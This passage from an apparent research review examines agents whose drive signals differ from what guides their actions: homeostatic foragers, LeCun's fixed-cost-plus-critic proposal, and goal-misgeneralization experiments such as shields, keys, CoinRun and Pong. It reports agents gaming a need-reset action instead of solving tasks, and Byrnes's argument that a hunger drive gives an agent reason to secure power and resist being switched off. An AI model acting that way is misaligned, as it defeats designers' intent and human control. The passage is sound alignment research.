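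### Other agents with a missing or altered need

The studies described here show ways an agent can satisfy a need without reading its level, or act on something other than that reading. None of them removes or contradicts the drive signal, and very few recent studies do.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained an agent that could either eat or pass food to a partner. In one condition, the partner's hunger counted in the agent's drive at half the weight of its own, but the agent could not observe the partner's energy. It learned to pass food often, and both stayed supplied. Agents that could also observe the partner's energy were more likely to pass food when it was low. In a second environment, the agent without this information fed its partner at widely varying energy levels, apparently out of habit rather than in response to need. Yoshida and Man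 trained these agents without the information from the start, so the result does not show how an agent that had learned to use it would behave after losing it.

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) deliberately separates an agent's readings of its needs from its estimates of them. The agent receives noisy readings of hunger, thirst and suffocation, and forms beliefs about their true levels from those readings and a built-in model of how its body changes. In the standard version, each reading is correct 65 per cent of the time. In another version, accuracy rises to 90 per cent for whichever need the agent believes is most urgent and falls to about 57 per cent for the others. The agent survived 41.4 per cent of trials in this version, compared with 19.9 per cent in the standard one.

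Acting on a belief is sensible when a third of the readings are wrong, and researchers can inspect this belief because it is an explicit quantity. It could still be mistaken, and Grimbly and colleagues point out that a badly miscalibrated belief could direct the better readings to the wrong need. They did not test this possibility.

In their follow-up, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) tested two changes. One made readings of the most urgent need more reliable, and the other made the agent want food and water more as its deficits grew. On the original eleven layouts, agents with neither change survived for 56 per cent of an episode on average. More reliable readings raised this to 83 per cent, stronger preferences to 67 per cent (with too much uncertainty to rule out no effect), and both together to 94 per cent. On 72 further layouts, each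 change improved average survival. Longer survival alone therefore does not show which change caused it. Similarly, Hayes's figure of −0.008 measures a result of the agents' choices, not the reason for them.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three visible needs and an action that reset all of them to zero. In a task that involved finding a key and opening a door, agents succeeded in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. With the action, the needs stayed close to zero while the task went unsolved, even though solving it would have earned more reward. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, agents succeeded in all 20 runs of one setting.

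The display was still correct after the reset, because the reset changed the need itself. The needs existed only as numbers in the reward calculation, so once they fell to zero the agent had none. A conflict test on a simulated forager therefore has to change the energy value the agent receives as input without changing the energy that keeps it alive.

### Estimates that look ahead

One could object that an agent should act on more than its current reading. Biologists use the term allostasis for regulation that prepares for a need before it arises, and this idea is the theoretical motivation for Hayes's study. With the invented costs above, suppose 8 is the lowest safe energy and food is eight steps away. The agent should set off at 12, because the walk will use 4 units. An observer who saw a reading of 12 and thought the agent had no reason to hurry would be wrong.

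The objection is right that a gap between display and action is not always a fault. But a useful forecast can become outdated without any change in the agent. If each step starts to use half as much energy, the agent can wait eight more steps and still arrive with 8 units. If it keeps leaving at 12 units, it is preparing for a shortage that will not come. To tell a useful forecast from an outdated one, an experimenter can change something that affects future need, such as the energy used in moving or the distance to food, and see whether the agent's timing changes too.

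Hayes's results contain little evidence of this kind of foresight. Probes detected current low energy with a ROC-AUC of 0.914 in the sampled moments. They predicted a successful meal within the next five steps at 0.648, contact with a resource at 0.602 and a threat hit at 0.577. Early activity predicted whether the episode would succeed, at up to 0.802. The networks may also have anticipated hunger, but none of the probes tested for the agent's future energy.

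An experiment on people shows how a normally useful estimate can go wrong. In *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans*, Brunstrom, Burn and colleagues (2012) showed 100 volunteers either 300 or 500 ml of soup, while a hidden pump filled or drained the bowl so that half of each group ate 300 ml and half ate 500 ml. Immediately afterwards, hunger depended on how much people had eaten. Two and three hours later it depended on how much they had seen, and the amount eaten no longer had a significant effect. Ratings of fullness showed no effect of either amount. In a separate check two hours after the meal, people who had seen 300 ml but eaten 500 ml remembered about 475 ml, while those who had seen 500 ml but eaten 300 ml remembered about 601 ml. Memory of a meal is usually a good guide to later hunger, and Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that it helps people interpret signals from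 the gut, but the pump created a mismatch between the memory and those signals. The parallel with a robot is incomplete because participants rated their own hunger and there was no accurate gauge to compare the ratings with. The effect may also depend on how far people trust their memory. *Effects of eating rate on satiety* describes a later experiment in which remembered portions differed by a similar amount, about 109 ml, yet neither reported satiety nor later snacking changed. Those participants drank through a tube from a container they could not see, and may have relied on signals from their stomachs instead.

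## LeCun's proposal: fixed costs and a learned critic that predicts them

Researchers have to search a forager's network for any forecast of its own hunger. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) instead proposes an agent with one module that computes present needs and another that forecasts future ones. LeCun argues for this design but reports no tests of a working agent, so the failures discussed here are predictions that nobody has observed in an agent built this way.

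### The two costs

The agent's cost module produces a single number, called energy, that measures discomfort, so lower is better. For a state of the world *s*, the energy is the sum of a fixed intrinsic cost, IC, and a trainable critic, TC:

$$C(s)=IC(s)+TC(s)$$

$$IC(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\,IC_i(s),\qquad TC(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{l}v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

Each $IC_i$ is a drive that the designers hard-wire, such as hunger when energy reserves are low or pain when an outside force overloads the robot. The critic predicts the future intrinsic cost. The hunger term is thus a drive variable, and the critic contains a learned estimate of the same need's future level. This estimate is less hidden than the ones in the foraging agents because the designers know which module holds it.

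LeCun argues that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour might otherwise drift. However, a module called the configurator can change the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the current task. If it cut the weight on hunger from 1 to 0.1, a panel showing the hunger term could still read 70 while hunger added only 7 to the energy. LeCun describes the configurator as the most mysterious part of the proposal and does not specify how it would choose subgoals.

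To train the critic, a memory stores each state with its time τ and its intrinsic cost. The critic later retrieves a state together with the intrinsic cost from a time δ afterwards, and training reduces the squared error of its forecast:

$$L=\left\|IC(s_{\tau+\delta})-TC(s_\tau)\right\|^2$$

If the critic predicted a cost of 25 and the cost turned out to be 40, the loss would be 225. LeCun also allows more elaborate targets, such as a discounted total of future costs.

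LeCun speculates that pain and hunger in animals come from something like the intrinsic cost, while fear and elation come from something like the critic. On that view, a robot's "hunger" display would show the output of a fixed formula, but its "fear" display would show a learned forecast, which could be wrong even if every sensor worked.

### One planning step

When the agent plans, it goes through these steps:

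1. The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. The actor, which chooses actions, proposes a sequence of them.
3. The world model, a learned simulator, predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module computes the energy of each predicted state and adds the results.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, usually over several rounds.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and then plans again from what it perceives.
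7. The memory stores the states and costs, which can later train the critic.

Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. Running the world model takes a lot of computation, so LeCun uses the critic to predict long-term outcomes with as little simulation as possible.

A hypothetical warehouse robot shows how this can go wrong. Its only drive is hunger, equal to 100 minus its battery charge, and all weights are 1. Moving or waiting uses one unit of charge a minute, and a working charging point adds eight units a minute. The robot has 30 units of charge left. One charging point is two minutes away, and another is six minutes away in the opposite direction. The robot simulates two minutes of each plan, and for each simulated minute the critic predicts hunger ten minutes later.

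During training, every charging point with a lit lamp worked. Now the lamp on the near one is lit but the power supply has failed.

| Plan | Simulated hunger, minutes 1 and 2 | Critic's forecasts | Total cost | What hunger would really be | Total with correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near charging point | 71, 72 | 0, 0 | 143 | 81, 82 | 306 |
| Far charging point | 71, 72 | 36, 28 | 207 | 36, 28 | 207 |

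Simulated hunger is the same in both plans, so the robot chooses between them using only the critic's forecasts, and it goes to the near point. The lamp misleads the robot much as sweetness misleads an animal that seeks saccharin.

After it arrives, the robot replans every minute and each time decides to wait, because the critic still forecasts no hunger for a robot beside a lit lamp. Its panel accurately shows hunger rising from 72 to 82 over ten minutes. The robot is acting on a forecast that its hunger is about to end, but staff who see a hungry robot standing still may conclude that hunger no longer affects it. A second panel with the critic's forecast would have shown them why the robot was waiting, but not that the forecast depended on the lamp.

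### How the critic's mistakes can persist

The robot arrives twelve minutes after setting off and can then compare its forecast with the result. The loss is 82², or 6,724, so training should change the critic substantially. If one correction is enough, the robot will then head for the other point, now eight minutes away. It would leave with 18 units and arrive with 10, having lost time but suffered no lasting damage.

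The robot needs 20 units to recover from the mistake: two to reach the dead charging point, ten to discover the error and eight to reach the working one. A robot that started with 19 would also get the correction, but it would run out of charge a minute before reaching the working point. A robot that started with 11 would run out before the correction came.

Imagined experience could delay the repair. LeCun lets the memory store states that the world model has imagined as well as those the agent has perceived. Suppose the world model also predicts that lit charging points work, and the memory holds nine imagined visits that ended with no hunger for each real one. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is then the mean of the ten outcomes, which is 8.2 on arrival and 8.1 a minute earlier. The near plan's total rises only from 143 to 159.3, still well below 207, so the robot would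 make the same mistake again. The formula for hunger would still be correct, but in nine of the ten visits it would have been applied to a full battery that the world model had only imagined.

Correcting the critic may also fail to change what the agent does. Planning is slow, so LeCun proposes training a reactive policy to copy the actions that planning selects. Once trained, this policy acts directly on the perceived state, without using the world model or the cost module. If it had learned to head for lit lamps, it would keep doing so after the critic was corrected, until the agent planned again and retrained the policy. The cost module would still compute hunger and the panel would still display it, but neither the displayed hunger nor the critic's forecast would determine the action.

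### Byrnes's account of learned predictors

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's motivation system, describes a similar arrangement in animals. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce reactions such as salivating, and learned predictors elsewhere in the brain forecast them. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes applies the same scheme to future AI systems. The predictors estimate which innate signals a thought or plan will lead to, and one of them, the value function, estimates how good or bad the result will be, much as LeCun's critic does.

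In Byrnes's simplified circuit, an innate reaction can follow either direct evidence or the predictor's output. Someone holding a cracker salivates before tasting it because the circuit has no direct evidence yet and uses the prediction. When food reaches the mouth, the circuit overrides the prediction, and any mismatch trains the predictor. While the circuit is using the prediction, the prediction also serves as its own training signal, so if nothing around the animal changes, a wrong prediction produces no error and can persist until the next override.

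LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost separate from the critic, so a display panel could show present hunger without any forecast mixed in. In Byrnes's circuit, the same output carries innate reactions at some times and learned guesses at others, so a panel connected to it could show a guess as if it were a measurement.

Byrnes illustrates the account with a story from the therapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy overcame a fear of heights by standing on a tall ladder. His terror lasted about fifteen minutes and then suddenly vanished. Byrnes suggests that learned predictors kept signalling danger until an innate circuit overrode them, which gave them an error to learn from. The story fits this account, but it is one person's recollection, and other accounts could also explain it.

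### Byrnes's critique of the proposal

In a 2023 critique of LeCun's paper, Byrnes argues that the proposal leaves the hardest part of the design unsolved. LeCun lists drives that the intrinsic cost might include, such as hunger, curiosity and pleasure at human joy, but gives no formula for any of them. Some of these drives could work against human control. For example, a robot that minimises hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply if it expects that people might not recharge it. Byrnes adds that removing hunger from the list would not solve this problem, because many other goals give an agent reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

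The drives meant to make the agent kind are harder to specify than hunger, which designers can compute from a battery gauge. Byrnes guesses at one way to build them. People would score video frames for signs such as whether anyone nearby was happy or in pain, and a network would learn to reproduce the scores. The designers would then freeze the network and place it inside the intrinsic cost. Freezing the network stops it from changing, but it can still misjudge scenes unlike those that people scored. A panel labelled "concern for people" would show a learned estimate, even though it came from the fixed part of the agent.

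The critic would add its own errors. In Byrnes's terms, *outer alignment* is a match between the designers' intentions and the innate drives or reward, and *inner alignment* is a match between the learned value function and that reward. The frozen network could fail at outer alignment, and the critic could fail at inner alignment. The robot at the dead charging point has an inner alignment problem because its forecast is wrong even though its hunger formula is right.

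Byrnes argues that planning makes both kinds of error more dangerous because the agent searches for plans with low predicted cost, and a prediction can be low because the critic has misjudged the plan. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan with the lowest predicted cost will look about 25 points better than it is, on average. With ten plans, the gap is about 15 points. The agent regularly chooses a plan that the critic has overrated, even though the critic is unbiased across all the plans. Real errors may not be independent or normal, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

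Byrnes takes the existence of kind people as evidence that a suitable set of drives probably exists, but not as proof that engineers can reproduce it. His critique therefore leaves open whether LeCun's design could work. It does show that fixing the intrinsic cost keeps it matched to the designers' intent only if they chose the right cost to begin with, and that the learned critic could still mispredict that cost.

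### LeCun's case for fixed costs and guardrails

LeCun's main argument for the design is that objectives cope with change better than programmed behaviour. A rule to turn left to recharge fails if someone moves the charging point, but an agent driven to reduce hunger can look for another route. A world model also lets the agent imagine the result of a dangerous action and reject it without having to try it. The intrinsic cost can include safety terms. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things this cost could penalise.

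Such a guardrail would not necessarily save the robot at the dead charging point. Suppose the designers added a cost of 1,000 whenever charge fell below 20. With 21 units left, the robot simulates two more minutes of waiting and two minutes of travelling to the other point. Charge falls to 19 in both plans, so both incur the penalty and the choice still depends on the critic. The robot would have to simulate at least nine minutes ahead to see the difference, using a world model that represented the near point as dead. A rule outside the planner that sent the robot to a tested charging point at 20 units would work, but LeCun considers that kind of programmed behaviour brittle.

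LeCun still describes safety as a matter of engineering. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called recent incidents involving AI agents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to confine the agents. At an industrial AI event in Seoul in October 2026, he argued that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. These remarks concern how to contain current agents and do not explain how a critic would stay accurate in new situations, the gap Byrnes identified.

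The most direct reply to Byrnes is another researcher's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, which answers the critique passage by passage and suggests changes to the architecture. (H-JEPA is LeCun's design for a world model that predicts at several levels of detail.) In the discussion of the critique, Byrnes asked how a fixed cost could keep working if its inputs came from a perception system that was still learning. One suggested answer was to slow the world model's learning until the critic, the monitoring tools and the people in charge could keep up. That would mean fewer outdated forecasts, but the agent would adapt slowly. Slower learning would not help with a sudden change in the world, such as a failed power supply.

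There is still no agent on which to test these arguments. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now works on world models at a new company, AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. It also reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the approach to training world models but found that current models remain brittle. This brittleness matters because the intrinsic cost scores whatever the world model predicts. The reported work concerns prediction, and LeCun and colleagues do not appear to have published a working agent with the complete cost module.

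### Which mistakes correction would repair

Later training should correct a critic that is too optimistic about something common and survivable. The agent tries the plan, the intrinsic cost turns out higher than the critic predicted, and the critic learns from the difference. The robot that started with 30 units should correct its critic this way, provided real experience outweighs imagined experience in its memory.

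Overly pessimistic forecasts are harder to correct. If the critic wrongly predicts great hunger after any trip down a certain corridor, the agent will avoid the corridor and never collect the evidence that would correct the forecast. Burns lost the fear of heights only by staying on the ladder. The curiosity drive that LeCun suggests could push an agent to try the corridor, but it would also push the agent towards places where the critic's forecast was right. Needless avoidance usually just wastes time, but it could be dangerous if the corridor led to the only working charging point.

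Harm comes before correction when a single mistake is irreversible, or when the agent repeats it many times before the damage shows. A critic that forecasts only ten minutes ahead might rate a plan highly for months while the plan slowly wears out a battery. Testing beforehand cannot always prevent such harm. *What Values May an AI Learn?* discusses the most extreme case, the move from training to situations in which an AI could take control from people, where a test would carry the same danger it was meant to detect.

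Correcting the critic's predictions would never fix a harm that the intrinsic cost does not measure. If the robot blocked a fire exit while charging, its hunger would still fall exactly as the critic predicted. The critic's loss would be zero, and more training would reinforce its prediction that the plan has a low cost.

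## Game agents that followed shields, keys or the opponent's paddle

LeCun's agent exists only as a proposal, but researchers have trained simpler agents that kept following a cue after it stopped being useful. Three well-known experiments, two from 2022 and one from 2024, used small video games. The agents acted on learned stand-ins for danger, a goal or the position of a ball. None had a drive variable or a display, so none could show one motive while acting on another.

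### Shields after the monsters had gone

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed an agent in a grid with apples, shields and monsters that chase it. Each apple earns a reward of 1, and touching a monster brings a penalty of 1. If the agent is carrying a shield, touching a monster destroys both the monster and the shield, with no penalty. A good player therefore gathers shields while monsters remain and only apples afterwards. The agent sees the whole grid, so it always has the information it needs to switch.

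The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and then let it play for 200. The paper's companion website, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, has videos of the result. The agent picked up shields early on, as it should, but kept collecting many more after the last monster was gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples.

The length of training episodes determines how often an agent meets a grid without monsters. If the monsters lasted for 40 steps, the 25-step agent would never see a grid without them in training, so collecting shields would always be good policy there. The 100-step agent would spend 60 per cent of its training without monsters. In the test, 160 of the 200 steps would be free of them.

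The behaviour looks like fear that has outlasted the threat. If designers had given this agent a fear variable equal to the number of monsters, it would have been zero while the agent kept collecting shields. But it is unclear from the experiment whether the network contained anything like fear. It may have estimated danger and kept the estimate too high, or it may have valued shields directly, without estimating danger. An experimenter could look for an internal signal of danger and clamp it to a low value, as Chaturvedi and colleagues did with the energy units of their foragers. If the agent then stopped collecting shields, an estimate of danger had been driving it.

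The research team also had to do some engineering to get this result. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the paper, they explain that they knew from the start which mechanism they wanted to demonstrate. In early versions the agent ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. They also abandoned other ideas, including one in which a language model sometimes invented facts in its summaries, because the model's behaviour looked odd rather than purposeful. Monster Gridworld is therefore good evidence that this failure can happen, but a poor guide to its frequency.

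The team had hoped to build an agent that never stops training, but it typically failed to learn even to collect shields. They replaced the task with a simpler one, chopping trees. The agent learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped out the trees, although slower chopping would have earned more in the long run. It recovered only because the trees eventually grew back. Like the critic in LeCun's design, the continually trained agent could learn from a mistake only if it was still able to act afterwards.

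### More keys than the chests could use

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to open chests in a maze. The agent earned a reward for opening a chest, which used up one key, but not for picking up keys. Keys were scarce in the training mazes, which held twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

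The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because they signal progress more often than opened chests do.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later reused the game with fixed numbers of keys and chests. Their proxy goal rewards keys as well as chests. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent needs all 3 keys to open as many chests as it can, so the true goal and the proxy call for nearly the same behaviour, except that the proxy makes the agent fetch some keys sooner than is ideal. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, 7 keys are useless under the true goal, but the proxy still rewards them, so the agent takes long detours to collect them.

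Detours alone would reduce the reward of Langosco and colleagues' agent only slightly. Its discount factor was 0.999, so a chest opened 100 steps late was still worth about 90 per cent of its full reward. The agent lost more reward when it occasionally tried to collect the keys pictured in its inventory, which the game draws in a corner of the screen. It kept trying for the rest of the episode and left chests unopened. The inventory accurately displayed how many keys the agent held, and the agent could have used it to tell that it needed no more, but the network responded to the pictured keys as keys to collect.

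This experiment is relevant to wanting rather than fear, because the agent pursued something that had been useful only as a means. The researchers who built Monster Gridworld created an example on the same principle for Gopher, a language model, which had to ask for missing information before it could evaluate an expression. Gopher also asked questions when it already had all the information it needed.

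The keys agent had no engineered measure of its need for keys, but one would be easy to add. The designers could subtract the number of keys held from the number of unopened chests and treat any negative result as zero. With three chests left and five keys in hand, the measure would be zero even as the agent went to collect a sixth. This would be a divergence between drive and learned estimate only if the network also had a learned estimate that it needed more keys. An agent that simply valued keys could behave the same way without such an estimate.

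### An actor and a critic with different targets

Langosco and colleagues also examined an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game. In training, the only reward was a coin that was always beside the wall at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

They had trained the agent with PPO, a common algorithm that, like LeCun's design, has an actor and a critic. In PPO, the critic predicts future reward. Its prediction was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference.

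The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's forecast was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value touching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

In LeCun's design, the critic would be a reasonable source for a display of what the agent wants, because the planner consults it before each action. In PPO, the critic influences the actor only during training. A display connected to the CoinRun critic would have shown that the agent expected the most reward from stopping at the wall, while the agent ran straight past it. Of the results from these games, this comes closest to a readable motive that differs from the one behind the action. But the critic forecasts reward, and its designers did not build it to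 represent a need or to inform an observer.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, an agent hits a ball back and forth with a paddle controlled by the computer. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, noticed that the computer's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. They ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the computer's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities fit a straight line, was 99.6 per cent. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations were 99.5 and 96.4 per cent. An agent could therefore place its paddle almost as well by copying its opponent as by watching the ball.

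The researchers discovered this through an agent that they had designed to be readable. It works in three stages:

1. It lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as their positions.
2. It computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds.
3. It chooses an action from those numbers, using a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow).

The researchers train a small neural network to make the choices, then convert it into the tree. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle the steadier signal. If so, the agent had the same reason to prefer the paddle as the hunger agent had to prefer elapsed time over a noisy display.

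To check the finding, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. They tested the readable agent and a conventional one, a convolutional network that plays from screen images, both trained on the normal game. The table gives each agent's average scores over three training runs, along with a normalised score where random play is 0 and a human player is 100.

| Player | Score in normal Pong | Normalised score | With the opponent invisible |
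|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 0 | not reported |
| Human | 14.6 | 100 | not reported |
| Convolutional network | 16.4 | 105 | level of random play |
| Readable agent, all objects as inputs | 17.2 | 107 | level of random play |
| Readable agent, trained without the opponent as an input | 17.5 | 108 | still able to play |

The ball was as visible as before, so an agent that relied on it should have kept returning it. But the agents had never seen a screen without an opponent in training, and an unfamiliar picture might disrupt a network for other reasons. Another test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it once it has returned the ball, so its height no longer matches the ball's as the ball approaches the agent. Performance fell here too, even though an opponent that stands still should be easier to beat. The agents chose counterintuitive actions, according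 to *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a summary from the researchers' university, TU Darmstadt.

The Pong result concerns perception, since the ball's height is a fact about the game and not a need of the agent. It otherwise closely resembles the parallel wiring of a drive variable. The readable agent received the ball's height as an already computed number, along with a second number that nearly always matched it. When the two differed, the agent's actions followed the second number.

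### Why the importance maps looked reassuring

Before these tests, importance maps would have given an observer some reason to trust the conventional agents. These maps shade the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. For agents trained with PPO and with another algorithm, DQN, they highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent. This looks like a sensible Pong strategy, in which the agent watches the ball and aims it past the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues conclude from the agents' failures that such maps may not reflect the network's decisions faithfully or show enough detail.

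Lack of detail may be enough to explain the problem. Suppose an agent aims its paddle at a weighted average of two heights,

$$\text{aim}=r\times\text{opponent}+(1-r)\times\text{ball}$$

where *r* is its reliance on the opponent. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it hits the ball if its aim is within about 8 pixels. In normal play the opponent might be at 117 when the ball is at 120, and any value of *r* between 0 and 1 then gives a hit. Now suppose the opponent has stopped at 60.

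| Reliance on the opponent, *r* | Aim when the opponent is at 60 and the ball at 120 | Distance from the ball | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 54 | miss |
| 0.5 | 90 | 30 | miss |
| 0.1 | 114 | 6 | hit |

With a gap of 60 pixels, any reliance on the opponent above 0.13 makes the agent miss. An agent with *r* = 0.5 depends equally on the ball and the opponent. A map that shaded both equally would be accurate, but it would mislead an observer who assumed that the agent tracked the ball directly and used the opponent only to choose a shot. Because an agent can use the ball and still miss it, a fall to the level of random play does not prove that the convolutional network ignored the ball. The evidence that the ball hardly mattered comes from the readable agent's decision tree.

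Langosco and colleagues were more cautious about similar maps of the CoinRun critic. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and the researchers concluded that the wall seemed more important but the coin might also matter somewhat. They also found it hard to tell whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the critic's forecast, since dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it. They settled whether the coin mattered by comparing the forecasts with and without it.

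### Removing the opponent from the inputs

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the readable agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent. In the normal game it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the repair, a difference well within the variation between runs. It could win without seeing the opponent by hitting steep shots that are hard to return.

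Another remedy left the opponent in view but gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. The researchers report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. The extra reward also sped up early learning. A beginner agent made a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with every 2,230 steps without it.

Deleting an input works when designers know which cue is misleading and the network cannot reconstruct it, but neural networks are good at reconstruction. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the computed relations and left only the objects' properties, decision trees did worse in six of nine games, while neural networks that used the same objects did significantly worse in only one. The networks could work out distances and speeds from the properties that remained. A robot with memory could likewise make up for a clock that designers had removed.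 Deleting the opponent's position caused no such trouble in Pong, where even a network that guessed the position from the ball would have been using the ball.

### An agent that observed its own penalties

The website for Shah and colleagues' paper describes another experiment, in which the agent received a direct signal that it was making mistakes. The agent had to visit several coloured spheres in a simulated 3D space in the correct order, which changed from episode to episode. It earned a reward for visiting the right sphere next and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. It learned from these rewards and penalties in training and also received them as an input. During training, it shared the space with an expert that always followed the correct order but sometimes left partway through.

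The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The follower's inputs included the penalty for each wrong visit, so it had the information it needed to stop following. According to the team's post, this example needed no adjustment to produce the effect, unlike Monster Gridworld.

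Like the robots that followed the scene instead of the instruction, this agent received an accurate signal but acted on something else. The reward input is only partly comparable to a drive variable, though, because a hunger reading is available before the agent acts, while a penalty arrives after a wrong visit and can only inform later choices. The agent also had few penalties to learn from in training because the expert guided it.

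### Predicting what a trained agent will pursue

In all of these experiments, researchers found the stand-in after training. In May 2026, Brown and Young tried to predict which objects an agent would pursue in new situations from its training history alone. The agents trained in 8-by-8 mazes to fetch objects in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal. Copies of them then trained on a second goal, producing 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

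The researchers tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects. Some of the objects had a colour or one of two shapes that no agent had encountered as a goal. The 24 possible objects make 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. For the predictive model, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze, bringing the total to 298 agents.

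Shape generally influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the maze walls were black too. Agents often kept their goals from the first stage after the second. For example, an agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about what was new in the second goal.

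Brown and Young's model explains these effects with a few equations. It gives each object a value *v* for each agent. When the agent can choose between objects *a* and *b*, the probability that it reaches *a* is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{1+e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}}$$

where the 1 stands for the chance of reaching neither. Ten numbers, written as a vector *w*, describe the agent's current preferences. An object's value is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, where $\phi$ marks its colour and shape, and the matrix *S*, which is the same for all agents, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. Training on a goal *g* with no distractor raises that goal's value to a fixed target, 1/τ, and changes the agent's preferences to

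$$w'=w+\frac{1/\tau-v_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi_g$$

The numerator is the gap between the goal's current value and the target. If the agent already values the goal, the gap is small and training changes little.

With Brown and Young's fitted constants, the target is 1.43 and an untrained agent values a red cross at −1.38, so training on it closes a gap of 2.82. This training also changes the values of similar objects, leaving a blue cross at 0.57 and a red ring at −1.34. If both are in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross in 58 per cent of episodes, the red ring in 9 per cent and neither in 33 per cent. If the agent had trained on a blue cross first, training on the red cross would start from a value of 0.15, leaving a gap of only 1.28, and the agent would learn less than half as much about red.

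Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young note that their model resembles the standard theory of such learning. Blocking is similar to the head start in the hunger example, and it could lead an agent to make little use of a hunger reading that designers added late in training.

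The model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.7 per cent of pairs, excluding near-ties. The figure was 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the constants, but predictions for held-out agents were nearly as good. The researchers measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices on a scale where 0 means a perfect match.

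| Method | Mismatch on all 298 agents |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.368 |
| Model that uses only the latest goal | 0.204 |
| Model that ignores the order of goals | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible fit with one score per object and agent | 0.092 |

The full model's mismatch on held-out agents was 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and used it to predict those with two, the mismatch was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for uniform guessing. An agent's earlier goals therefore help predict its choices. The order of the goals adds little overall, although it can matter a good deal when the goals share a feature.

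These predictions come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and each agent was trained with only one random seed. Liao and Liang's language models learned quite different rules from different seeds, so some of the apparent effect of training history could be chance, but much of that chance variation should average out across so many similar agents.

The preference for shape may not hold elsewhere either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour, going to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The feature an agent favours seems to depend on the particular pictures as well as the network.

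## Models told how much reward to seek

None of the game agents had a setting for how much reward to seek, so observers had no stated target to compare with the agents' pursuit of useless shields and keys. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a model with such a setting. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recordings of other agents. When the model is run, an operator tells it how much reward to collect.

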